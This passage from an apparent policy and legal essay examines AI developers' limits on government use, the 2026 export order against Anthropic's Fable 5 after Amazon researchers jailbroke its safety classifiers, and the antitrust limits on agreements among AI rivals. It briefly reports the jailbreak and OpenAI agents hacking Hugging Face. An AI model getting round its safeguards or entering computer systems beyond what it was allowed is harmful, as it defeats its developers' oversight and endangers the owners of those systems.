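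Selling on conditions differs somewhat from declining to sell, however. Rozenshtein himself would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry about models that refuse to cooperate during an operation. The customer may also be unable to switch suppliers. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) points out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all build Claude into products that federal agencies use, and that nobody can later identify reliably which software was written with Anthropic's coding tool. This objection is strongest against a supplier that changes its terms once the customer depends on it, and much weaker against one that states its limits before signing and offers to help the customer switch, as Anthropic did.

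Governments can protect themselves against suppliers that try to limit them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes designing military systems so that the state can replace any one company's model. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), federal officials are drafting procurement rules that would make AI vendors grant irrevocable rights for any lawful government use. Under such rules, a company could still refuse to sell, but it could no longer sell with restrictions on lawful use.

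A second argument is that someone has to act when the legislature doesn't. In remarks quoted by Conor McGlynn in Compact magazine, Amodei said that Congress should settle the matter but "doesn't move fast", and that Anthropic could meanwhile judge where the technology was getting ahead of the law. He had a point in late February, when Duffy found that lawmakers had so far contributed one letter, in which four senators asked both sides to keep talking. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observed more broadly that contract negotiators, rather than legislatures or international bodies, were making the most consequential decisions about how AI may be used.

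But a legislature may have left a practice alone because a majority wants it to continue, and a company that treats every gap in the law as an oversight will end up overruling that majority. Voters can also replace an inactive legislature. In November 2026 Democrats won back both the House and the Senate, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*, while negotiators were still working on the final defence bill. If companies have captured the legislature, other companies are an unlikely remedy. Sylvain describes an administration that pressed for moratoria on state AI laws to advance the industry's interests. A developer that supported such a moratorium could hardly use the absence of law to justify its own limits on the state. Anthropic, which has asked Congress for binding rules, is in a better position to make that argument.

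Refusal also brings a dispute into the open. Agencies must consult the public when they write regulations, but Goodwin and Salem note that procurement lacks many of these safeguards. Some contracts also hide a practice from judges, who then cannot rule on it. Babel Street helped to build a phone-tracking product called Locate X, and its contracts barred any mention of the data in court records, according to reporting summarised by AEI, a Washington think tank.

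How much the public learns depends on the government's reaction, though. If the Pentagon had quietly changed suppliers, few people would have heard of the red lines. Companies also choose which refusals to publicise, and publicity can be profitable. Sanders and Schneier thought that Anthropic's reputation for standing up to the Pentagon was quite possibly worth more than the contract, because the leading models were so alike that users preferred the best one to the tenth best only about six times in ten. (They wrote within days of the ban, before Anthropic had put its possible losses in the billions.) Goodwin and Salem would rather rely on career officials, who have no commercial interest in refusing. A civil servant's disclosure about withheld aid to Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. They acknowledge that a president determined to overreach can drive such officials out, so their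 argument supports protecting these officials but does not yet make them a substitute for a supplier's refusal.

The most general argument is that dispersed power is safer than concentrated power. McGlynn thinks Americans would prefer a future in which no institution, public or private, has sweeping control over their lives. *Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr 2019) examines a similar claim by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who wanted technology companies to act as a neutral power alongside governments. Eichensehr accepts that the companies are strong enough to challenge a state, but notes that they also add another layer of power over individuals. She partly answers the charge that they are undemocratic by pointing out that users choose a company and can leave it, with some inconvenience. That answer doesn't apply to government contracts, because the people a security agency watches are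 not the supplier's customers and so cannot leave.

Companies that are formally separate from the state may also add to its power in practice. The legal scholar Avidan Cover argued in 2014, in an article that Yan Fang cites in the *Virginia Law Review*, that service providers cannot check government because they have a vested interest in cooperating with it. If he is right, five developers under contract to the same state increase its power more often than they limit it. Eichensehr also warned that companies that had moved from colluding with governments to resisting them could easily move back.

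### Trusting neither side

Sanders and Schneier advise against assuming that either the Pentagon or Anthropic acts for the public. The Pentagon will try to fight as effectively as the law allows, and companies will posture to win customers. They argue that people who find autonomous weapons or mass surveillance unacceptable should get the law to forbid them, and those who dislike officials coercing suppliers should strengthen the legal protections around procurement. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, similarly asks whether the public can set the terms, whichever institution applies them. She adds that surveillance is already routine, and Anthropic's red line would not have removed any existing cameras. In 2020 every American city with more than a million people had police licence plate readers, and 46 percent of those cities used facial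 recognition.

This advice assumes that the public has a working route to legislation. Verfassungsblog's *Private Power, Public Values* (2026), by Lucas Henrique Muniz da Conceição, considers what happens without one. Stronger state control over technology companies may protect rights in a consolidated democracy, but a government with authoritarian tendencies can use the same control to restrict those rights. His example of justified resistance is Twitter's 2021 refusal to suspend accounts and remove content about protests in India. He still wants both private and public power to face structured accountability.

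Somebody has to judge whether the institutions are healthy, and in practice this will be the company that has just received an unwelcome order. If it can declare a democracy broken whenever it loses an argument, it is under no constraint. It helps to assess each institution separately. In the spring of 2026 the US executive branch threatened Anthropic with two contradictory punishments, while a court blocked the broadest sanctions within four weeks and a Senate committee drafted rules within four months. When courts and a legislature work that well, a company can justify resisting the order until one of them decides, but not afterwards. The case for longer resistance is stronger where secrecy keeps the matter from both.

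### One company's limit and a collective limit

Rozenshtein's solution, in which the company keeps its principles and the government finds another vendor, works only if another vendor will do what the first refused to do. The availability of other vendors is also why he thought Anthropic's stance could not really constrain the government. A single company's limit is easy to defend largely because it restricts the government so little. If every developer adopts the same limit, the government can no longer avoid it by changing supplier, and the limit begins to work like a law, though no legislature passed it.

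A collective limit by AI companies would not amount to a full veto. Sanders and Schneier note that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so it would have something to use even if every large company refused. The state could also build its own systems, as Goodwin and Salem recommend, or pass a statute. A collective limit would mostly delay the government and leave it with worse tools. How close that comes to a veto depends on how far the open-weight models lag behind those the companies withhold, and on how urgently the government needs the capability.

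Agreement among rivals might seem to make a limit more legitimate, because more people have endorsed it. That depends on how they came to agree. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer refuses an ordinary government request with probability 0.2 and an abusive one with probability 0.6. One refusal then multiplies the odds that the request is abusive by three. If five developers refuse independently, the factor is

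$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}\right)^5 = 243.$$

If one developer decides and the other four have promised to follow, the factor is still only three. Real companies fall somewhere between this and full independence, since they hire the same people and read the same news. But independent refusals by companies as different as Anthropic and xAI would be good evidence of overreach, and much stronger evidence than a pact among the same companies. A government would find the pact harder to break, so the more powerful form of collective action gives outsiders less reason to trust it.

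A limit that developers set jointly needs more justification than one set by a single company. The developers should publish their reasons, define narrowly which use they refuse, and say in advance which decision by a court or legislature would end the refusal.

### Domestic surveillance and tax inspection

If all five developers refused to let the state use their models for mass surveillance of its own citizens, they would fill gaps in US law. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies collecting foreigners' messages also collect Americans' messages. Officials can search the collection for Americans without a judge's approval if the search has a foreign intelligence purpose, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* explains that they can describe most searches that way. The bill it supports would require a warrant,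 with exceptions for emergencies. Agencies have also bought location data that they might otherwise have needed a warrant to collect.

A joint refusal to assist with surveillance protects people who cannot protect themselves because they don't know they are being watched. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than mistaken compliance, since the agencies lose some capability only until a court or Congress overrules the developers, whereas after compliance the state already has the files. The difficulty is defining which surveillance to refuse. Rozenshtein notes that AI analysis of public information may be just what an intelligence agency needs to find a genuine threat, and that reasonable people disagree about how much automated surveillance is appropriate. Five companies that refused all of it would be settling that disagreement themselves, but they would leave most of it to Congress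 if they refused only the bulk analysis of private data without a warrant.

Now suppose that the same five developers refuse to let tax inspectors use their models. This refusal is plainly worse, although they could defend it with nearly all the same arguments. A model that checks each tax return against bank records analyses the private data of millions of citizens and will make mistakes, and the legislature wrote the tax code before anyone imagined such a tool. But the legislature did impose the taxes and give inspectors the power to collect them, and a citizen who receives a wrong bill knows about it and can appeal. The developers also pay taxes, so they would gain from weak enforcement whatever their stated reasons.

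If only one developer refused to supply the tax agency, it would hardly matter, because the agency would buy from another. Rozenshtein imagined a similar case, in which xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under some future president. He thought the president should be able to stop doing business with the company. If all five developers refused, the president would have no other supplier, and honest taxpayers would pay for the taxes that others evaded.

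Subject matter alone does not separate the two cases, and small changes can reverse them. If a president orders the tax agency to audit his critics, developers who refuse to pick out the names are resisting an abuse as serious as illegal surveillance, as long as they keep supplying AI to ordinary tax inspectors. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring Congress's approval before the executive branch uses advanced AI systems in its most abuse-prone functions. Conversely, then, suppose Congress adopted that rule, debated a surveillance system in public and approved it with warrants and audits, and the courts upheld the law. A company head who found the system repugnant could keep his own company out of it. If he persuaded his four competitors to promise the same, they would be blocking a law that the voters' representatives had passed.

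## How government rules shape joint action

The surveillance law in that example followed a public debate, and the courts had upheld it. The orders that US officials gave to AI developers in June 2026 had neither advantage. Rules are institutionalised when they are general, the government publishes them in advance, and a court can review how officials apply them. Discretionary intervention is a government order aimed at one company or case without such a rule behind it.

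A general rule puts all five rival developers in the same position, so they have a reason to argue about it or comply with it together. An order against one developer leaves the other four to choose whether to defend it, keep quiet or take its customers.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had long said that models of this class were too good at hacking to release openly, so it gave Fable classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

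Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around these safeguards (a jailbreak). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

Accounts of the next day conflict. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that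 he refused.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop supplying the two models to any foreign country or foreign national, including foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

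Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In public, officials talked about the jailbreak. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

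Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The company ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in that result, but it had outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response was out of line with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

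The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If officials were mainly worried about who had access, Anthropic's point that weaker models could do the same things did not address that concern.

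### Did other companies raise the alarm?

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. It cited anonymous sources and named none of the five. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* repeats the claim and adds that The Information also reported warnings from other technology executives. Herrera and Nolan, who interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides, mention only Amazon.

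Amazon's part is well established, since Anthropic confirmed that the order followed the Amazon report. The story of the five others is plausible but thinly sourced, and nothing published shows that any of them was a rival frontier developer. If one was, it would have been helping the state against a competitor, which is the reverse of a check on government. Jassy's motive is also unclear. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all laboratories' frontier models, and it is not known whether he expected an export order.

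### Was access to a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but none was nearly as broad as this one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

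The letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Both require an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a chatbot is a release. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Commerce Department wrote in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not reveal it.

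The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed export rule, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. Treating distillation more strictly would be odd. The government had a stronger case on the foreign employees who handle the weights, since weights can be copied and taken abroad.

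Other lawyers disagreed about how weak the order was. Lawfare described the legal framework as at least plausible on its face, unlike the attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground". Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. Such suits face a further obstacle because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review agency decisions.

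This discretionary order rested on a general, published law, but the law was worded so loosely that nobody reading it on 11 June could have predicted the letter. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the criteria. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they asked whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard, who would decide to restore access, and why the department had skipped the public notice that the statute requires for emerging technology.

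### How the order ended

Anthropic complied and sent technical staff to Washington. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give officials earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It asked for these practices to become strong regulation, "applied equally across frontier model developers".

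According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The deal also bound only Anthropic, so other developers learned nothing about what would keep their own models on sale.

The episode did produce some joint action. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, and how easy it is to find and turn into a weapon. With an agreed scale, a developer could answer an alarming report in terms that officials already accept. OpenAI was not in the first group, although Anthropic invited others to join. Kahn (2026) suggested in *Anthropic's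 Fable model is back* that the omission might show the distrust between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The restriction of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. The Information reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be approving access "customer by customer".

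OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. The executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But Anthropic had lost its best model two weeks earlier after declining a similar request, and OpenAI was almost certainly aware of that. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" and that it was working with officials on a repeatable process.

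OpenAI had given Anthropic little public help. Altman was still publicly silent about the export order on 18 June, the day after he sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting while Amodei sat across the table. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff the company had privately argued forcefully to the government that American AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The freedom to hire from anywhere is an inclusive good in Olson's sense, because every developer employs foreign engineers, but getting a competitor's flagship model back on the market is not.

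Silence may have looked safe to other developers, because an administration official had told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. Less than two weeks later, a source explained the request to OpenAI by saying that GPT-5.6 had reached that level. OpenAI was treated more gently than Anthropic, most likely because it had shown officials the model in advance and accepted their terms. One person told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House", and other developers could reasonably conclude that good private relations with the White House protected them better than any common position would.

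### Why firms regulate themselves under threat

Anthropic proposed its jailbreak scale, a voluntary standard, after a scare. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) built an economic model of such standards in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, the public can get a law passed only by informing itself, organising and lobbying against firms that lobby back. Firms can adopt a voluntary standard first, and they make it just strict enough that the public decides a political fight is not worth it.

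A stripped-down version shows how this works. Let $L$ be the protection a law would give, $s$ the protection under the voluntary standard, $p$ the chance that a campaign for the law succeeds and $k$ its cost to the public. If the campaign fails, the voluntary standard stays in place. Campaigning is worthwhile only if $p(L-s) > k$, so the firms can prevent it by setting

$$s^* = L - \frac{k}{p}.$$

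Suppose a law is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it costs 20 and has an even chance of success. The firms then offer a voluntary standard worth 60, because a campaign for the remaining 40 would gain the public only 20 on average, which is what it costs. The public gets 60, compared with the 30 it could expect from campaigning without the standard (50 on average, less the 20 spent). Suppose also that each point of protection costs the firms half a point and that opposing a campaign costs them 10. The standard costs them 30, while a fight would cost 35 on average (25 from the law plus the 10). Both sides gain because they avoid the cost of a fight.

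The bargain gets worse for the public as organising gets harder. If a campaign costs 40, the firms need to offer only 20, and if it costs 50, they need not offer anything. The standard therefore depends on the public's political strength as well as the size of the danger.

Maxwell and his co-authors tested whether the threat of regulation leads firms to release less toxic chemical waste. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and found that firms reduced their releases more where membership was higher. The measure is imperfect, since members of conservation groups are also customers and neighbours who can put pressure on a factory without legislation.

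Self-regulation of this kind helps the public when people can see what the firms are doing and the firms cannot easily undo it. A chemical plant that has installed cleaner equipment will seldom remove it, but an AI developer can easily rewrite a safety policy, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy in February. If the standard falls after the campaign has ended, people have to campaign again. The public also does not gain if it is mistaken about the standard. In the first example, firms that claim to offer 60 and deliver 20 will still prevent a campaign, and the public will be worse off than if it had fought for its 30. Firms also have no reason to satisfy people who could never have joined the campaign, such as foreigners.

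The model also assumes that the firms know which law they are trying to avoid. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no such target, so the company offered measures that might reassure officials. One was a classifier that blocks more ordinary programming work to stop a technique that, by Anthropic's account, exposed no special danger. A general threat of legislation at least gives all the developers something to prevent together, whereas after 12 June only Anthropic urgently needed to make concessions.

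### The rules already in force

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed general rule for frontier models. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and respect copyright, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission, details one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

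The US states of California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

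### A focal point

Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, now called a focal point. A published rule can serve as a focal point for rivals that would be nervous about negotiating with one another. In a stag hunt, the rule gives each of them a reason to expect the others to cooperate.

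The EU code comes closest to giving developers a focal point. Four of the five main developers accepted the same safety chapter without having to agree on anything among themselves, and xAI's partial signature suggests that the safety chapter was easier to accept than the copyright chapter. New York's legislators also used a focal point, reworking their act to follow California's closely, including the revenue threshold, so a company can meet both with largely the same paperwork.

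These rules give developers much less to converge on for the hardest question, when to stop, because none of them sets a capability level at which everyone must do so. The code and the state laws leave each company to define the risks it will not accept, so the companies coordinate on publishing a framework but can still disagree about what belongs in it.

### A floor under competition

A rule that binds every company stops any of them from winning business by being less careful, as the law did in the game between two suppliers. Meta could refuse to sign the EU's voluntary code, but the duties in the AI Act still apply to it, and it has to show some other way of meeting them. It can avoid those duties only by keeping a model out of Europe, as it did in 2024 with a version of Llama that handles images.

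California's law sets a weaker floor than Europe's. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that owes the full duties, while the European maximum is at least 3 percent. A developer may also lower its own standard under the California law if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore prevents secret undercutting much better than open undercutting.

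Neither law requires developers to observe the red lines in the Pentagon dispute. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. A developer can therefore take on surveillance work that a rival has refused without breaking any frontier AI law. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would do more to support the red lines than any of these statutes, because it would restrict the government as the buyer.

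### Protection from retaliation

Under the AI Act, the Commission must tell a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. If Lutnick had had to follow similar steps, Anthropic would have had days or weeks to show that other models could do what Fable had done. That delay would matter if a jailbreak really were dangerous, but a rule can allow an emergency suspension of a few days and require a hearing soon afterwards.

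State laws give developers no such federal protection. California's act bars employers from retaliating against employees who report dangers, but it does not protect employers from the federal government. The act had been in force for more than five months when Anthropic received the letter.

General rules can also serve as a pretext. Judge Lin found that officials had used a published procurement statute to punish Anthropic for its speech. More detailed rules make this harder because a court can compare what officials did with what the rule required, but an agency may still apply a sound rule more eagerly to a company it dislikes. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted that the order disclaiming licensing came shortly before an export control that critics considered a licence. A developer can rely very little on an executive order that the same administration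 can work around within two weeks.

### The bills before Congress

Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a Senate bill from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Obernolte was one of the four members who had questioned Lutnick in June. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

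A pending bill can influence what companies do before it sets any binding minimum standard. In the model of Maxwell and his co-authors, firms respond to the law they expect, so a serious bill should raise the standard they adopt voluntarily. It also gives them a shared reason to lobby. Developers that face three state laws have an interest in a single federal one. If the federal law replaces the state laws, its minimum standard matters more than theirs, because no state law would remain to make up for a weak one.

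To protect developers from a repeat of what happened in June, a federal act would have to specify when the Commerce Department may block a model, what evidence it needs and who hears appeals. An act that dealt only with safety plans and incident reports could be a good safety law and still leave the department's power to issue "is informed" letters unchanged.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Nvidia and the five main frontier developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories accept four layers of oversight, all inside or paid for by the company:

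- internal controls on how it builds and runs its models
- an internal team that monitors model safety
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews compliance

The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

Besides the deadlines for teams, auditors and minimum standards, the 3 December meeting set two other milestones, according to CNA. By 31 December, each company is to announce a process for controls that monitor its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in critical areas and keep the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January, the companies aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The wording about computer systems is probably a response to the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's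 agents that summer.

The accord has some features of a rule and lacks the important ones, as a comparison with the other measures shows.

| Measure | Who is covered | Criteria known in advance | Who can overrule officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter of 12 June | One company | No | Courts, within narrow limits |
| Request to OpenAI | One company | No | Nobody, since OpenAI agreed |
| EU AI Act | Every developer that sells in Europe | Yes | EU Court of Justice |
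| California's act | Every large frontier developer | Yes | State courts |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | In outline | Nobody |

It is closer to a published request. It treats the signatories alike, which neither intervention in June did, and its dated milestones let outsiders see who is late. But a developer that meets every milestone gains no right to release a model, and a developer that never signed has no obligations under it.

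Signing the commitments has some features of collective action. Six rivals made the same promises in public, and each can now be more confident that the others will also spend money on auditors. But the White House convened them, and they made the promises to the government rather than to one another. No signatory can demand another's audit report, and none loses anything if another drops out. A company that only wanted to stay on good terms with the administration would also have signed.

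Meta's signature is the best evidence for that reading. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and Meta refused the EU code, yet it signed this accord. It may have signed because the accord commits signatories to far less than the code does, or because refusing a president is riskier for an American company than refusing the Commission, particularly after June. Either way, Meta was complying with a request. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had called for outside testing and common standards before the White House asked, so for them signing was partly a step towards a goal they already shared. The accord can therefore be compliance for some signatories and collective action for others.

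The companies accepted the accord while Congress was considering binding laws, and a voluntary standard that looks adequate makes those laws less urgent. The model of self-regulation therefore suggests watching whether the auditors publish their findings. If they do, legislators can judge whether the standard is worth having in place of a law. If the findings go only to the boards, the accord could discourage legislation without much improving safety.

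The promises may have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a company's failure to keep its published privacy promises as deception. A developer that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one might be open to the same charge. The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier, so the accord did not prompt it. The inquiry covers the whole industry, but the commission chooses which companies to charge, and a developer in dispute with the White House has reason to wonder whether the dispute will affect that choice.

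## Antitrust law and agreements between AI rivals

The signatories of the White House Accord made their promises to the government. If they had made them to one another instead, they would have had to worry about section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Taken literally, that would forbid almost any contract, since a contract restrains whoever signs it. The Supreme Court has therefore long read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints.

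Judges use one of two tests to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, certain agreements are illegal whatever their purpose or effect, and the plaintiff only has to prove that the competitors made one. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed pacing agreements, lists price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions in this category. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then show that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs seldom win under the rule of reason, so the choice of test often decides the case.

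Both tests require an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint that regional phone companies had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons not to expand. But competitors can agree without meeting or signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema manager sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose a minimum ticket price on rival cinemas. The distributors carried out most of the plan. The Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had received the invitation and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

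Anyone who loses money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month for AI models, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less for six months. Each subscriber has lost $6, for a total of $120 million. The developers therefore owe $360 million, and the plaintiffs can collect all of it from any one developer. Price fixing and similar conduct can also be a crime, and executives can go to prison for it.

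### Petitions, boycotts and standards

Antitrust law lets competitors jointly ask the government for almost anything. In the early 1950s, a group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to turn voters and state officials against long-distance trucking, partly through material that hid the railroads' role. The truckers sued and lost. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not reach joint efforts to influence the making or enforcement of laws, even if the companies only want to hurt a competitor. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to lobbying of executive officials, and the Court later extended it to lawsuits. This principle, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, has an exception for shams, such as a string of baseless suits meant only to tie a rival up in court.

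Five developers could therefore sue together over a supply chain risk designation, or jointly ask Congress to ban warrantless AI surveillance, without needing permission for either.

Rival AI developers face much more antitrust risk if they agree to stop selling to the government than if they lobby it together. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor clients at the city's expense, agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more than its rates of $30 an hour in court and $20 for other work. Within about two weeks, with the courts close to breakdown, the city raised both rates to $35. Many people thought the old rates were disgracefully low and that the clients would benefit from better-paid lawyers. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court nevertheless held the boycott illegal per se. The lawyers argued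 that they had been petitioning the government. The Court replied that the railroads in *Noerr* had sought a restraint of trade from the government, whereas the lawyers had imposed one themselves to get legislation.

The lawyers also relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had boycotted white merchants from 1966 to demand desegregation and fair treatment, and the merchants had won $1.25 million in the state courts. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects a nonviolent boycott with political aims. But the Court explained in 1990 that the residents were customers seeking equal rights, while the lawyers were competitors seeking a higher price for their services.

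Competitors cannot easily defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to quote prices that customers could compare before choosing an engineer, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) treats this passage as a serious obstacle for AI developers. The Court did not reject every argument about safety, but it said that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable.

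The last of these decisions, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), concerns standards. The National Fire Protection Association, a private group, writes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. When it considered approving plastic pipe for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. They argued that Noerr protected them because they were only trying to influence a code that legislatures would adopt. The Court disagreed, because the association's members included companies with money at stake and its code kept plastic pipe out of the market even where no government had adopted it.

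### Four agreements between developers

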